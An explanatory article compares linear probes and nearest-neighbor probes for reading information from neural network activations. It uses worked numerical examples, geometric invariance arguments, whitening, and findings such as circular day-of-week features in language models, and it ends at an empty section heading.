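# Nearest-neighbor probes and linear probes for reading hidden-layer content

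## What do a linear probe and a nearest-neighbor probe each do?

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers run on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry information about some property of the input. For example, a probe can test whether a language model's activations separate past tense from present, or whether those of a vision network trained without labels separate cats from dogs. The two most common kinds are linear probes and nearest-neighbor (kNN) probes. A linear probe computes a score for each class by multiplying each activation by a learned weight and adding up the results. A kNN probe learns no weights. It finds the labelled examples whose activations are closest to those of a new input and uses their labels to classify the input.

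### Vectors, frozen networks and held-out scores

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers they produce are activations. An input's representation at a chosen layer is the list of activations the network produces there. Both probes treat this list of d numbers as a vector, a point in a space of d dimensions. In practice d is large. It is 384 for the smaller image networks in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), and between 2,048 and 4,096 for the six language models in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026).

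A language model produces one vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher has to pick one or combine them. Kavuri and colleagues take the vector at the last token. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) average over the tokens instead and probe eight places inside each layer.

In *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the original network is a function f, its representation of an input x at layer l is f_l(x), and the probe is a second function g that maps f_l(x) to a predicted property z. The network is trained first, and its weights stay frozen while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare their probes to thermometers, which should not heat the thing they measure. If training the probe also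 adjusted the network, the network would start to encode the property, and a good score would describe the adjusted network rather than the original. Freezing the network also saves computation, because one pass over the data is enough to store every representation on disk. With one large image network, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through the network but read about 6,000 a second from storage.

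A probe's score has to come from held-out data, meaning examples that were not used to set it up. If a kNN probe uses a single nearest neighbor and is tested on its own stored examples, each example's nearest neighbor is itself, at distance zero, so the probe returns that example's own label. A linear probe can also get a misleadingly high score on its training examples. Kavuri and colleagues probe for 23 kinds of mistake that students make in mathematics, using 565 labelled wrong answers. On a representation of 4,096 numbers, a 23-class linear probe has about 94,000 adjustable values but only about 450 training examples, so it can fit almost any labelling, including a random one. They therefore divide the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and keep all questions on one topic in the same part. Accuracy on the unseen topics is between 41% and 47%, depending on the model,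 compared with 9.6% for always guessing the most common mistake.

Claiming that a representation contains a property is different from claiming that the property is easy to read there, and both are different from claiming that the network uses it. Belinkov warns that probing accuracy shows a correlation between the representation and the property but doesn't show whether the network's predictions depend on the property. Kavuri and colleagues give the same warning about their result.

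### The linear probe

For each class c, a linear probe has a weight vector w_c, as long as the representation, and a constant b_c. Given a representation h, it computes the score w_c · h + b_c for every class and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c(h) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot h + b_c)}{\sum_{j} \exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}$$

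In statistics, this classifier is called softmax regression or multinomial logistic regression. The boundary between any two classes, where their scores are equal, is always flat. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more than three.

Training looks for the weights and constants that make the following loss as small as possible over N labelled examples, where y_i is the correct label of example i:

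$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(h_i) \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{c} \lVert w_c \rVert^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy. An example adds nothing to it if the probe gives the correct label a probability of one, adds 0.69 at a probability of one half, and adds more and more as the probability approaches zero. The second term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the size of the weights and is scaled by λ. Large weights let a probe base its answer on small accidental differences between training examples, so the penalty is meant to improve accuracy on new data, at the expense of some fit on the training data.

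This loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum. Alain and Bengio cite this as an advantage of linear probes over deeper ones. Two people who fit the same data with the same positive λ will get the same weights if they train to convergence, but many published probes stop earlier.

### The nearest-neighbor probe

A k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) probe uses a bank, a stored set of labeled representations. To classify a new representation, called the query, the probe measures how close it is to every vector in the bank, keeps the k closest, and predicts the most common label among them. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai, et al., 2026) defines it this way, as a majority vote with no classifier to train.

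"Close" can mean two things here. Euclidean distance, ‖h − h_i‖, is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity compares directions only and ignores how long the vectors are:

$$s_i = \frac{h \cdot h_i}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h_i \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity s_i runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. For vectors rescaled to length one, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2s_i, so both measures put the neighbors in the same order. The orders can differ when the vectors have unequal lengths.

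A plain majority vote gives the k-th neighbor as much say as the first. The usual alternative comes from Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, where a neighbor with cosine similarity s counts exp(s/τ). The total for class c is

$$V_c = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{k nearest},\; y_i = c} \exp(s_i/\tau)$$

and the class with the largest total wins. The number τ is the temperature. At Wu and colleagues' value of 0.07, a neighbor with similarity 0.9 counts about four times as much as one with similarity 0.8. Raising τ brings the vote back toward one neighbor, one vote; lowering it toward zero leaves the decision to the single most similar neighbor. The code is short. The version in MMSelfSup, a software library for self-supervised learning (training on unlabelled data with a task made from the data itself), rescales all vectors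 to length one, multiplies queries by bank to get the similarities, keeps the top k, applies exp(s/τ), and adds up the results by class.

### Six points by hand

Suppose a network has a hidden layer of only two numbers, and six labelled images have the representations below. The query, an unlabelled image, is at (6, 0).

| Representation | Label | Euclidean distance to query | Cosine similarity to query |
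|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 0) | cat | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| (6, 8) | cat | 8.00 | 0.60 |
| (6, −8) | cat | 8.00 | 0.60 |
| (4, 3) | dog | 3.61 | 0.80 |
| (4, −3) | dog | 3.61 | 0.80 |
| (−1, 0) | dog | 7.00 | −1.00 |

Within each class, the points above the horizontal axis mirror those below it, so the second coordinate doesn't help separate the classes and its weight in the linear probe is zero. Along the first coordinate, the cats are 1, 1 and 6 units to the right of 5 and the dogs are the same distances to the left, so the boundary is the vertical line at 5. The penalty λ determines how steeply the scores change across that boundary. With λ = 0.1, minimizing the loss makes the cat score minus the dog score about 1.84 × (first coordinate − 5). At the query the difference is 1.84, which softmax converts to a probability of about 86% for cat. With λ = 1, the slope drops to 0.59 and the probability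 to about 64%, so the answer is still cat.

Without a penalty, the slope keeps growing for as long as training runs, because a straight line separates these two classes perfectly and a steeper slope always gives a lower loss.

With k = 3, the kNN probe uses the three nearest points, which by Euclidean distance are the dogs at (4, 3) and (4, −3) and the cat at (11, 0). Cosine similarity picks the same three points but ranks the cat first. A majority vote gives dog, two to one, under either measure. The weighted vote at a temperature of τ = 0.07 gives cat by nearly nine to one, because the cat has a weight of exp(1/0.07), about 1.6 million, while each dog has a weight of exp(0.8/0.07), about 92,000. The two dogs together outweigh the cat only at temperatures above about 0.29.

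Other settings change the answer too. With k = 1, Euclidean distance gives dog and cosine similarity gives cat. With k = 5, cosine similarity and equal votes, the two far-off cats at similarity 0.60 are also counted, and cat wins three to two. The six points are not enough to determine which label is right. Finding out which settings do better on a given representation requires a held-out set of many queries with known labels.

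### Where the two probes came from

Belinkov traces probing to Köhn and to Gupta and colleagues, who in 2015 trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to see which grammatical and semantic properties they encoded. Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image networks a year later, with a linear probe at every layer.

The last step of an image classifier is a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to rearrange their content until a weighted sum can pick out the classes. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so it can lose information about the image but cannot add any. The raw pixels would therefore be the best representation if only the amount of information mattered. Linear probes measure how far the rearrangement has progressed at each layer.

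Alain and Bengio's best-known measurement uses ResNet-50, an image network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe for these classes was wrong on 94% of validation images after the first of the network's sixteen blocks and on 31% after the last. In between, the error rose only once, by one percentage point. To keep the probes manageable, Alain and Bengio averaged each feature over all positions in the image, which left 256 numbers at the first block and 2,048 at the last. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer vectors rather than better arranged ones.

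The steady improvement with depth was found in convolutional networks trained with labels on the same task that the probes tested. Odonnat and colleagues ran more than 144,000 linear-probe evaluations on newer image and language models, most of which were not trained for a single task, and found that the final layer's output is often not the best place to probe.

The kNN protocol was developed for a different purpose, to score image networks trained without labels. Wu and colleagues trained a network to treat each of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs as its own class. During training, they stored a 128-number vector for each photograph in a "memory bank". To test the network, they predicted a new image's label by a vote among the labels of the 200 most similar vectors in the bank, using the exponential weights above.

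Earlier work had mostly scored such networks with a linear classifier, often a support vector machine (a linear classifier fitted with a different loss). Wu and colleagues saw no clear reason why features learned on one task should be linearly separable for another task not specified during training. Their network had learned by comparing images through cosine similarity at τ = 0.07, so a kNN vote using the same similarity measure and τ matched how it was trained. This argument is fair for their network but weaker for kNN scoring in general, since there is no particular reason to expect good cosine neighbors from a network that learned in some other way. They reported both linear and kNN scores.

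Caron and colleagues adopted the weighted vote because their linear probe's scores varied a lot with the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps in training. The kNN probe has no learning rate, needs only one pass over the data, and worked best with k = 20 in most of their runs.

### What each probe leaves to choose

For a linear probe, the researcher sets:

- the penalty λ
- the learning rate
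- the length of training

A linear probe doesn't need a chosen learning rate or number of passes if a solver runs until the loss stops falling. Kavuri and colleagues come close to this by using a standard solver with a limit of 200 iterations, and they use the same penalty for every layer and model. On large image collections, people usually train the probe in small steps and stop after a set number of passes. Both settings can then affect the score, as Caron and colleagues found. Buchanan and colleagues give typical values (a learning rate of 0.0002 and a penalty setting of 0.01) but add that researchers often adjust them case by case.

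For a kNN probe, the researcher sets:

- the number of neighbors k
- the distance measure
- the temperature τ, or equal votes

Current practice varies on all of these, so two papers that report "kNN accuracy" may have used quite different procedures. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026), a paper on self-supervised image features, stays close to the older protocol, with cosine similarity, τ = 0.07 and k = 20. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) uses the same kind of vote with k = 50 and τ = 0.1. *Less Is More* (2026), a paper on satellite images, gives neighbors equal votes and picks k (from 1 to 20) and the distance measure separately for each dataset. The kNN classifier in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, uses five neighbors with equal votes by default.

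Any settings not fixed in advance need to be chosen on separate labelled data. Trying twenty combinations on the test set and reporting the best one lets the test labels influence the probe. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* avoids this by building the bank from 80% of the labelled training data, choosing settings on the other 20%, and only then using the test set.

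## How does the geometry of a representation affect each probe?

Multiplying one of a network's activations by 100 for every input preserves the information in the vectors, since dividing by 100 recovers the old values. A linear probe can compensate with a weight 100 times smaller. A kNN probe has no weights to adjust, so that activation counts 10,000 times as much in its squared distances.

### Changes that a linear probe can absorb

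Replace every representation h with h′ = Ah + m, where A is an invertible matrix and m is a fixed vector. This is an invertible affine map. It can rotate, stretch, skew and shift the whole cloud of points, and a second map of the same kind undoes it. Given any linear probe on the old vectors, choose new weights and constants as follows:

$$w_c' = (A^{-1})^\top w_c, \qquad b_c' = b_c - w_c' \cdot m$$

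The new score, w_c′ · h′ + b_c′, then equals the old score, w_c · h + b_c. So every linear probe on the old vectors has a counterpart on the new ones that gives identical answers, and vice versa. Without a penalty, the lowest loss a linear probe can reach is the same in both cases.

An L2 penalty breaks this equality, because it depends on the size of the weights and the counterpart's weights have a different size:

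$$\lVert w_c' \rVert^2 = w_c^\top (A^\top A)^{-1} w_c$$

The two sizes agree for every possible weight vector only when AᵀA is the identity matrix, that is, when A is a rotation or a reflection. Ng (2004) proves in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that rotations leave the predictions of L2-penalized logistic regression unchanged. Shifts also leave them unchanged, because only the constant b_c has to change and the penalty doesn't include it. Stretching a direction does affect the predictions, because the probe can then use that direction with smaller weights and a lower penalty. Scaling all vectors by the same factor s has the same effect as dividing λ by s². Using a single λ for every layer, as Kavuri and colleagues do in their experiments, therefore penalizes the layers equally only when their vectors are of similar size.

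*Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (Xu and Liu, 2023) states that a loss with a weight penalty is invariant to invertible linear maps, but this holds only when the penalty is zero. For example, if every vector is doubled, weights half as large give the same scores and a quarter of the penalty.

Even an unpenalized probe can depend on the geometry in practice because of how people train it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that in linear models, gradient descent (the usual method of training in small steps) makes progress first along the directions in which the data vary most. If training stops early, the probe has therefore learned mostly from those directions.

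Longer training doesn't always remove the dependence. As with the six labelled images, the weights of an unpenalized probe never settle if a flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the boundary then approaches the one with the widest margin, which is the greatest Euclidean distance to the nearest training example. Stretching the space can change which boundary that is. The boundary also converges very slowly, because its error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

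### Changes that keep the same neighbors

The same map turns the squared Euclidean distance between a query h and a stored vector h_i into

$$\lVert h' - h_i' \rVert^2 = (h - h_i)^\top A^\top A \,(h - h_i)$$

When a matrix A and a shift m are applied to every vector, m cancels out of the distances between them. All distances change by the same factor, whatever vectors are in the bank, only if AᵀA is a multiple of the identity matrix. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling meet this condition. Any other A scales some differences more than others, so it can change the order of the neighbors.

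Rotations and reflections also leave cosine similarity unchanged, because they preserve lengths and dot products. Rescaling any single vector by a positive factor doesn't change it either, because cosine similarity ignores length. Shifts can change it, because it measures angles at the origin and a shift moves the points relative to the origin. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) proves that uneven stretching can change which points are nearest neighbors by cosine similarity, while rotation and uniform scaling cannot.

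| Change to the vectors | Linear, no penalty | Linear, L2 penalty | Euclidean kNN | Cosine kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | same | same | same | same |
| Shift of all vectors | same | same | same | can change |
| Uniform scaling | same | same if λ changes to match | same | same |
| Different scaling for each vector | can change | can change | can change | same |
| Uneven stretching or skewing | same | can change | can change | can change |

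The six labelled images from the previous section show two of these effects. Subtracting their mean, (5, 0), moves the query from (6, 0) to (1, 0) and the dogs at (4, 3) and (4, −3) to (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The dogs are now on the opposite side of the origin from the query, so its three nearest neighbors by cosine similarity are the three cats, and a majority vote with k = 3 changes from dog to cat. The Euclidean vote stays at dog because subtracting the mean doesn't change any distances.

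Multiplying the first coordinate of the original points by ten leaves the two cats directly above and below the query 8 units away, but moves the nearest dogs from 3.6 units to 20.2, so the Euclidean vote changes to cat. The linear boundary moves from 5 to 50 and the query from 6 to 60, so the linear probe still classifies the query as cat.

Two representations can therefore have equal linear probe scores but very different kNN scores even when they have the same content, meaning that an invertible map turns one into the other.

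### One informative coordinate among a hundred others

On the same representation, one probe can be always right while the other does no better than guessing. Suppose a representation has 101 coordinates. The first is +0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs. The other 100 are drawn from a standard normal distribution, independently of each other and of the label.

For two vectors of the same class, the first coordinate adds nothing to the squared distance. The 100 irrelevant coordinates add 2 each on average, so the mean squared distance is 200. For two vectors of different classes, the first coordinate adds 1, so the mean is 201. The standard deviation is about 28 in both cases, so given one stored vector from each class, the one from the query's class is closer only about 51% of the time.

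With a bank of 1,000 vectors, half from each class, the nearest neighbor has the right label about 54% of the time, and a majority vote among 20 neighbors is right about 60%. Cosine similarity does no better, because the first coordinate adds or subtracts only 0.25 in the dot product, while the combined contribution of the other coordinates has a standard deviation of 10.

A linear probe can be perfect here. It needs a positive weight on the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Xu and Liu give a formula that makes the contrast exact for a linear probe trained on squared error, with K classes of equal size:

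$$\text{lowest loss} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2K} - \frac{1}{2K}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_T^{\dagger}\,\Sigma_B\right)$$

Σ_B is the covariance matrix of the class means, Σ_T is the covariance matrix of all the vectors, and the dagger marks a (generalized) inverse. The trace compares the variance between classes with the total variance along the same directions. In the example, both variances are 0.25 along the first coordinate, so the trace is 1 and the loss is zero, and the 100 irrelevant coordinates don't affect the result.

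Multiplying the first coordinate by 100 makes it +50 or −50. The squared distance between points in different classes rises to about 10,200, while the squared distance between points in the same class stays near 200. Each point's nearest neighbors now all share its label, so the kNN probe is perfect. The linear probe's result doesn't change, because both variances in the formula rise to 2,500 and the trace is still 1.

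A perfect linear probe may exist but take many labels to find. Ng proved that if a learning method's predictions don't change when all the inputs are rotated, as with L2-penalized logistic regression, the number of examples it needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of coordinates, even if only one coordinate matters. In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant coordinate, the error of such a probe rose toward 50% as the total number of coordinates increased to 1,000. In the 101-coordinate example, a probe fitted by least squares finds the exact rule once it has about 102 labelled vectors, one for each number it fits.

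Irrelevant coordinates can also make a kNN probe systematically wrong if they vary more in one class than in the other. As the number of such coordinates grows, a nearest-neighbor classifier assigns almost every query to the less variable class, as *Robust nearest-neighbor methods for classifying high-dimensional data* (2009) explains. If each irrelevant coordinate in the example has variance 1 for cats and 1.5 for dogs, the mean squared distance is 200 between two cats, about 250 between a cat and a dog, and 300 between two dogs, so a dog is typically closer to the cats than to other dogs. The squared distance between the class means would have to exceed 50 to outweigh this effect, but it is 1. The linear probe's boundary at zero still separates the classes perfectly.

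### Does the network itself fix the distances?

A network could contain such a stretched coordinate without affecting its output, because the next layer can shrink it back. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested this by inserting an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and folding its inverse into the final classifier. In a small network trained to read handwritten digits, all predictions stayed the same. Cain also compared each test image's ten nearest neighbors by cosine similarity before and after the change. The mean overlap was 0.72, measured as the number of neighbors in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

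Cain describes this as 28% of neighbors changing, but that is too high, because an overlap of 0.72 between two sets of ten means that about eight of the ten neighbors stayed. A stronger distortion, on a small network for color photographs, stretched some directions 20 times as much as others and changed the single nearest neighbor for about 37% of images. Cain didn't measure how often the new neighbor had a different label, so the effect on a kNN probe's accuracy is unknown.

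Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way a two-layer network without nonlinearities can compute a given function. They found that its hidden vectors can be put in almost any arrangement, which allows much larger changes than stretching. With a nonlinear digit classifier, they moved the hidden vectors of 1,024 training images until the activations formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image.

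In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved that a broad class of function-preserving changes to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer can only add, duplicate or scale features in the hidden vectors. Each of these alters Euclidean distances. A duplicated feature counts twice in the squared distance, a feature scaled by α counts α² times, and an added feature can contribute to every distance even if the output never depends on it.

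These results show what is possible, but trained networks may be much less arbitrary. Braun and colleagues found that if the hidden vectors and the output weights are as small as the task allows, the geometry is fixed up to rotation and reflection. The output of these networks is also the least affected by random noise in the weights. Low test error and resistance to input noise do not fix the geometry in this way. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which choosing the smallest weights also fixes the geometry of nonlinear networks, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the output. Training that favors small weights could therefore produce distances that reflect the task, but high accuracy alone is not evidence that a network's distances do.

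### An easy feature and a hard one

Even with ordinary training, a feature's contribution to the distances between representations can be far out of proportion to its importance to the task. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on strings of 32 binary inputs to report two independent features: an easy one, the value of a single bit, and a hard one, the parity of four other bits (whether an odd number of them were ones). The networks reported both features perfectly on held-out strings.

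The last hidden layer was nevertheless organized mostly by the easy feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature only about 5%. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the vectors along their top two principal components, the directions of greatest variance, they saw two clusters that matched the easy feature and no trace of the hard one. When they kept only those two components, the network's output was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one.

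The bias arose partly because the networks learned the easy feature first, almost at once. Training them on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The other cause was that a nonlinear feature such as parity can be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. But some training methods eventually reversed the bias when used with dropout (randomly switching off units during training). In one type of image network, shape accounted for more variance than color, although color was easier to learn.

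The imbalance also distorted the results of representational similarity analysis, a common way of comparing networks that checks whether they place the same pairs of inputs close together. Two networks that both computed parities could score as less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy features.

Both features are linearly decodable from the last hidden layer, because the network's output layer is a linear classifier that reads them there. Lampinen and colleagues measured variance and similarity but did not run a kNN probe, so the following claims about neighbors are inferences. If the total variance is 1, both features are balanced, and their effects add up, then two inputs that agree on the easy feature are at a mean squared distance of 1.0, and two that disagree are at 3.0. For the hard feature, the distances are 1.9 and 2.1. A kNN probe should therefore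 find the easy feature with little trouble but have more difficulty with the hard one.

The nearest-neighbor probe can still succeed on the hard feature. The easy feature has only two values, so at worst it divides the bank into two halves. Within the query's half, the average squared distance from the query is 0.9 for inputs that agree with it on the hard feature and 1.1 for those that disagree. Whether that difference is enough depends on how the remaining 45% of the variance is spread. In the 101-coordinate example, by contrast, 100 irrelevant coordinates vary independently, and no stored vector matches the query on all of them.

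t-SNE plots, which are designed to keep near neighbors together in two dimensions, showed a similar pattern in the same experiments. With one easy feature, the plots separated the hard feature fairly clearly, but with four easy features, the hard one was difficult to make out. Each added binary feature can double the number of groups, which leaves fewer stored examples in each.

Trained probes can also rely more on the feature with more variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers, some of them linear, on the frozen vectors to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one.

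### Standardization and whitening

Standardization subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This removes arbitrary differences in scale, such as one coordinate running from −50 to 50 while the rest run from −2 to 2. That matters for language models, where a few coordinates can dominate the distances. Subtracting the mean also sets the origin, which a cosine kNN probe needs to measure angles.

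In the 101-coordinate example, standardization turns ±0.5 into ±1. The mean squared distance between classes becomes 204, compared with 200 within a class. With the bank of 1,000, the accuracy of the nearest neighbor rises from 54% to about two-thirds, and that of a vote among 20 neighbors rises from 60% to about 85%. But standardization also turns ±50 into ±1, so kNN's accuracy on the stretched version falls from 100% to these same levels.

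Standardization rescales each coordinate separately, so it can miss a signal that lies in a combination of coordinates. Suppose two coordinates contain the same large random number, and one also contains a small signal. Both coordinates have a large variance, so standardizing them leaves the signal small. The signal stands out only in the difference between the coordinates, where the random number cancels.

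Whitening deals with such cases by rescaling along the directions in which the data actually vary. With mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it replaces h with

$$\tilde{h} = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

The new vectors have variance one in every direction and no correlations. The squared Euclidean distance between two of them is

$$\lVert \tilde{h} - \tilde{h}_i \rVert^2 = (h - h_i)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - h_i)$$

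which is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the original vectors. It measures each difference in standard deviations along its own direction.

Whitening also removes the dependence on coordinates that distinguished the two probes. If an invertible affine map turns one representation into another, their whitened versions can differ only by a rotation or a reflection, which changes neither Euclidean nor cosine neighbors. Whitening also makes an L2-penalized linear probe invariant to invertible affine maps.

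However, whitening gives every direction equal weight, including directions that contain only noise. In Cain's digit network, the variances along different directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening multiplies the weight of the lowest-variance direction relative to the highest by about 2,400 in a squared distance. The kNN probe can then use a faint but reliable signal in that direction, but if the direction contains only noise, the noise counts as much as the network's strongest feature.

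The problem is worst when Σ is estimated from few vectors. If there are no more vectors than coordinates, full whitening generally makes all the vectors equidistant, which erases the neighbor structure within the bank. Kavuri and colleagues' data, with about 450 training answers and up to 4,096 coordinates, would be such a case. Kornblith and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to comparisons between networks. When a representation has at least as many coordinates as there are examples, no measure that is invariant to all invertible linear maps can distinguish one full-rank representation from another. The usual precautions are to add a small constant to every variance before dividing, or to whiten only the directions with the most variance.

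Whitening can improve linear and kNN accuracy on real image features. Kalapos and Gyires-Tóth (2024) report gains of 1–5% in *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning*, but they whitened during training as well as testing, so the networks they compared also differed.

Another option is to use the covariance within classes instead of the total covariance. This shrinks the directions in which members of the same class differ and enlarges those in which they agree. Suppose that in the 101-coordinate example the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.05 within each class. Dividing by 0.05 instead of the total standard deviation of about 0.5 puts the classes 20 units apart along it, which adds 400 to the squared distance between them. The kNN probe is then nearly perfect. *On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier* (2024) lists learned distances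 of this kind among the remedies for high-dimensional data. But such a distance is fitted to the labels, so the kNN probe now requires training and has to pass the same held-out tests as a linear probe.

### What a choice of distance assumes

The choice of distance determines which differences between vectors matter. With raw Euclidean distance, we assume that one unit of activation matters equally along every axis. With cosine similarity, we assume that a vector's length is irrelevant and that the origin is a meaningful point from which to measure angles. With Mahalanobis distance, we assume that one standard deviation matters equally in every direction, even where the network's activations vary little.

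Researchers disagree about which of these suits neural networks. Kornblith and colleagues argue that the scale of a direction carries information. Networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, and Euclidean distances between activations have proved useful, for example for judging how alike two images look. On this view, whitening discards information learned in training. Cain recommends whitening, or measures that stay the same under any invertible linear map, because the network's output doesn't determine the scale.

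Lampinen and colleagues' results cast some doubt on the first view but don't establish the second. In their networks, the scale was far from random. It reflected how easy a feature was and when the network learned it, even though both features mattered equally to the task.

When a linear probe scores well but kNN on the raw vectors scores badly, running kNN on whitened vectors can help to explain why. If whitened kNN scores well on held-out data, the relative scale of the directions was the obstacle. If it also scores badly, the signal may occupy too few directions among too many others, as in the 101-coordinate example, or the estimate of Σ may be too poor to use.

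## When can neighbors find content that a linear probe misses?

With just two coordinates, a kNN probe can succeed where a linear probe fails, the reverse of the 101-coordinate example. In one such case, the vectors form four tight clusters of equal size at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and each vector's label is the sign of the product of its coordinates. The clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are positive and the other two are negative. Each query's nearest neighbors come from its own cluster, so a kNN probe is always right.

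No single line can match that. For any weights and constant b, the linear scores at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2b, and so do the scores at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A perfect probe would need one sum to be positive and the other negative. The best line cuts off one corner and classifies three of the four clusters correctly, or 75%.

Logistic regression doesn't even find that line. Both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so the gradient of the loss is zero when the weights are zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights minimize it. The fitted probe therefore gives every vector a probability of one half. Whitening doesn't change this, since the coordinates already have equal variance and no correlation.

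In a real sample the clusters are almost never exactly equal, so the weights are small rather than zero, and the accuracy is close to arbitrary. If the cluster at (1, 1) has slightly more training examples than the other three, the probe classifies only that cluster correctly and scores 25% on a balanced test set. If it has slightly fewer, the probe classifies the other three correctly and scores 75%.

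A linear probe can decode the sign of each coordinate here, but not whether the two signs agree. If a later layer added the product of the two coordinates as a third coordinate, a linear probe could decode agreement perfectly.

The kNN probe succeeds only because its bank covers all four clusters. Without the examples at (1, 1), the nearest stored vectors to a query there are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both have the wrong label, so the vote is wrong every time.

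### Separate clusters and curved boundaries

A linear probe's flat boundary can separate two classes only if their convex hulls don't overlap. (The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.) A kNN probe needs most of a query's nearest neighbors to share its label, so it can work even when a class consists of many scattered clusters or curves around another class.

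Suppose one class fills a disc of radius 1 and the other fills a ring around it, between radius 2 and 3. The convex hulls overlap and the class means coincide, so logistic regression again fits zero weights, while Euclidean kNN does well if the bank is dense enough. Cosine kNN fails because the classes differ only in vector length, which cosine similarity ignores. Adding the squared length as a coordinate would let a linear probe separate the classes perfectly.

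Such failures are harder to produce in many dimensions. A hyperplane in d dimensions can split up to d + 1 cluster centers into any two groups, as long as no three centers lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. The four centers above lie in one plane, and moving one out of it along a third coordinate would let a linear probe separate the classes. Eight cell types with three tight clusters each have only 24 centers, so a linear probe could normally tell all eight apart in a representation of 768 numbers. If it can't, the clusters may be too spread out, or the probe may be badly trained.

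### Days of the week on a circle

A linear probe can sometimes read a curved feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, close to the corners of a heptagon. They found the circles with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

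A linear probe can pick out any one of seven days spaced evenly around a circle, because a line can cut off any one corner of a heptagon. If day c sits at angle θ_c on a circle of radius 1, the probe can use the weights (cos θ_c, sin θ_c) for that day. The day's score is then the cosine of the angle between it and the query. The right day scores 1, the days on either side score 0.62, and the rest score lower. The "circular probe" of Engels and colleagues is also linear, mapping the top five principal components to the two coordinates of the circle by least squares. They used it to move a hidden vector to another day's position, which shifted the model's answers to questions such as what day is two days from Monday.

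According to the 2025 conference version, these features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. They are nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

Whether a linear probe succeeds therefore depends on the label as well as the shape. A line can separate the weekend from the other days because Saturday and Sunday are next to each other on the circle. If the label instead alternates from Monday to Sunday, any line gets at least two of the seven days wrong, because a line crosses a circle at most twice and the label changes six times around the week.

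The months are a more natural example. Whether a month has 31 days changes ten times around the year, so if the months lie on a circle, the best straight line classifies only eight of the twelve correctly. A kNN probe with labelled examples of every month could get all twelve. But the linear probe has this limit only when it is restricted to the plane of the circle. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the months probably differ in other directions too, and a linear probe on the full vectors can use those differences.

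kNN's accuracy depends on how tightly the examples of each day cluster. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured this in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using 32,799 excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day. In the plane of the circle, vectors for the same day had a root-mean-square scatter of 0.65 circle radii, while adjacent days were only 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter is round and Gaussian, any classifier limited to that plane would identify the correct day only about two-thirds of the time.

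Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues made seven versions of each excerpt, one per day, and subtracted their average. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared. With this smaller scatter, the same calculation gives an error below 1%. An ordinary kNN probe doesn't have the seven versions to average. A linear probe on the full vectors may cancel some of the shift if other coordinates reflect it too.

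### Erasing a property from linear probes only

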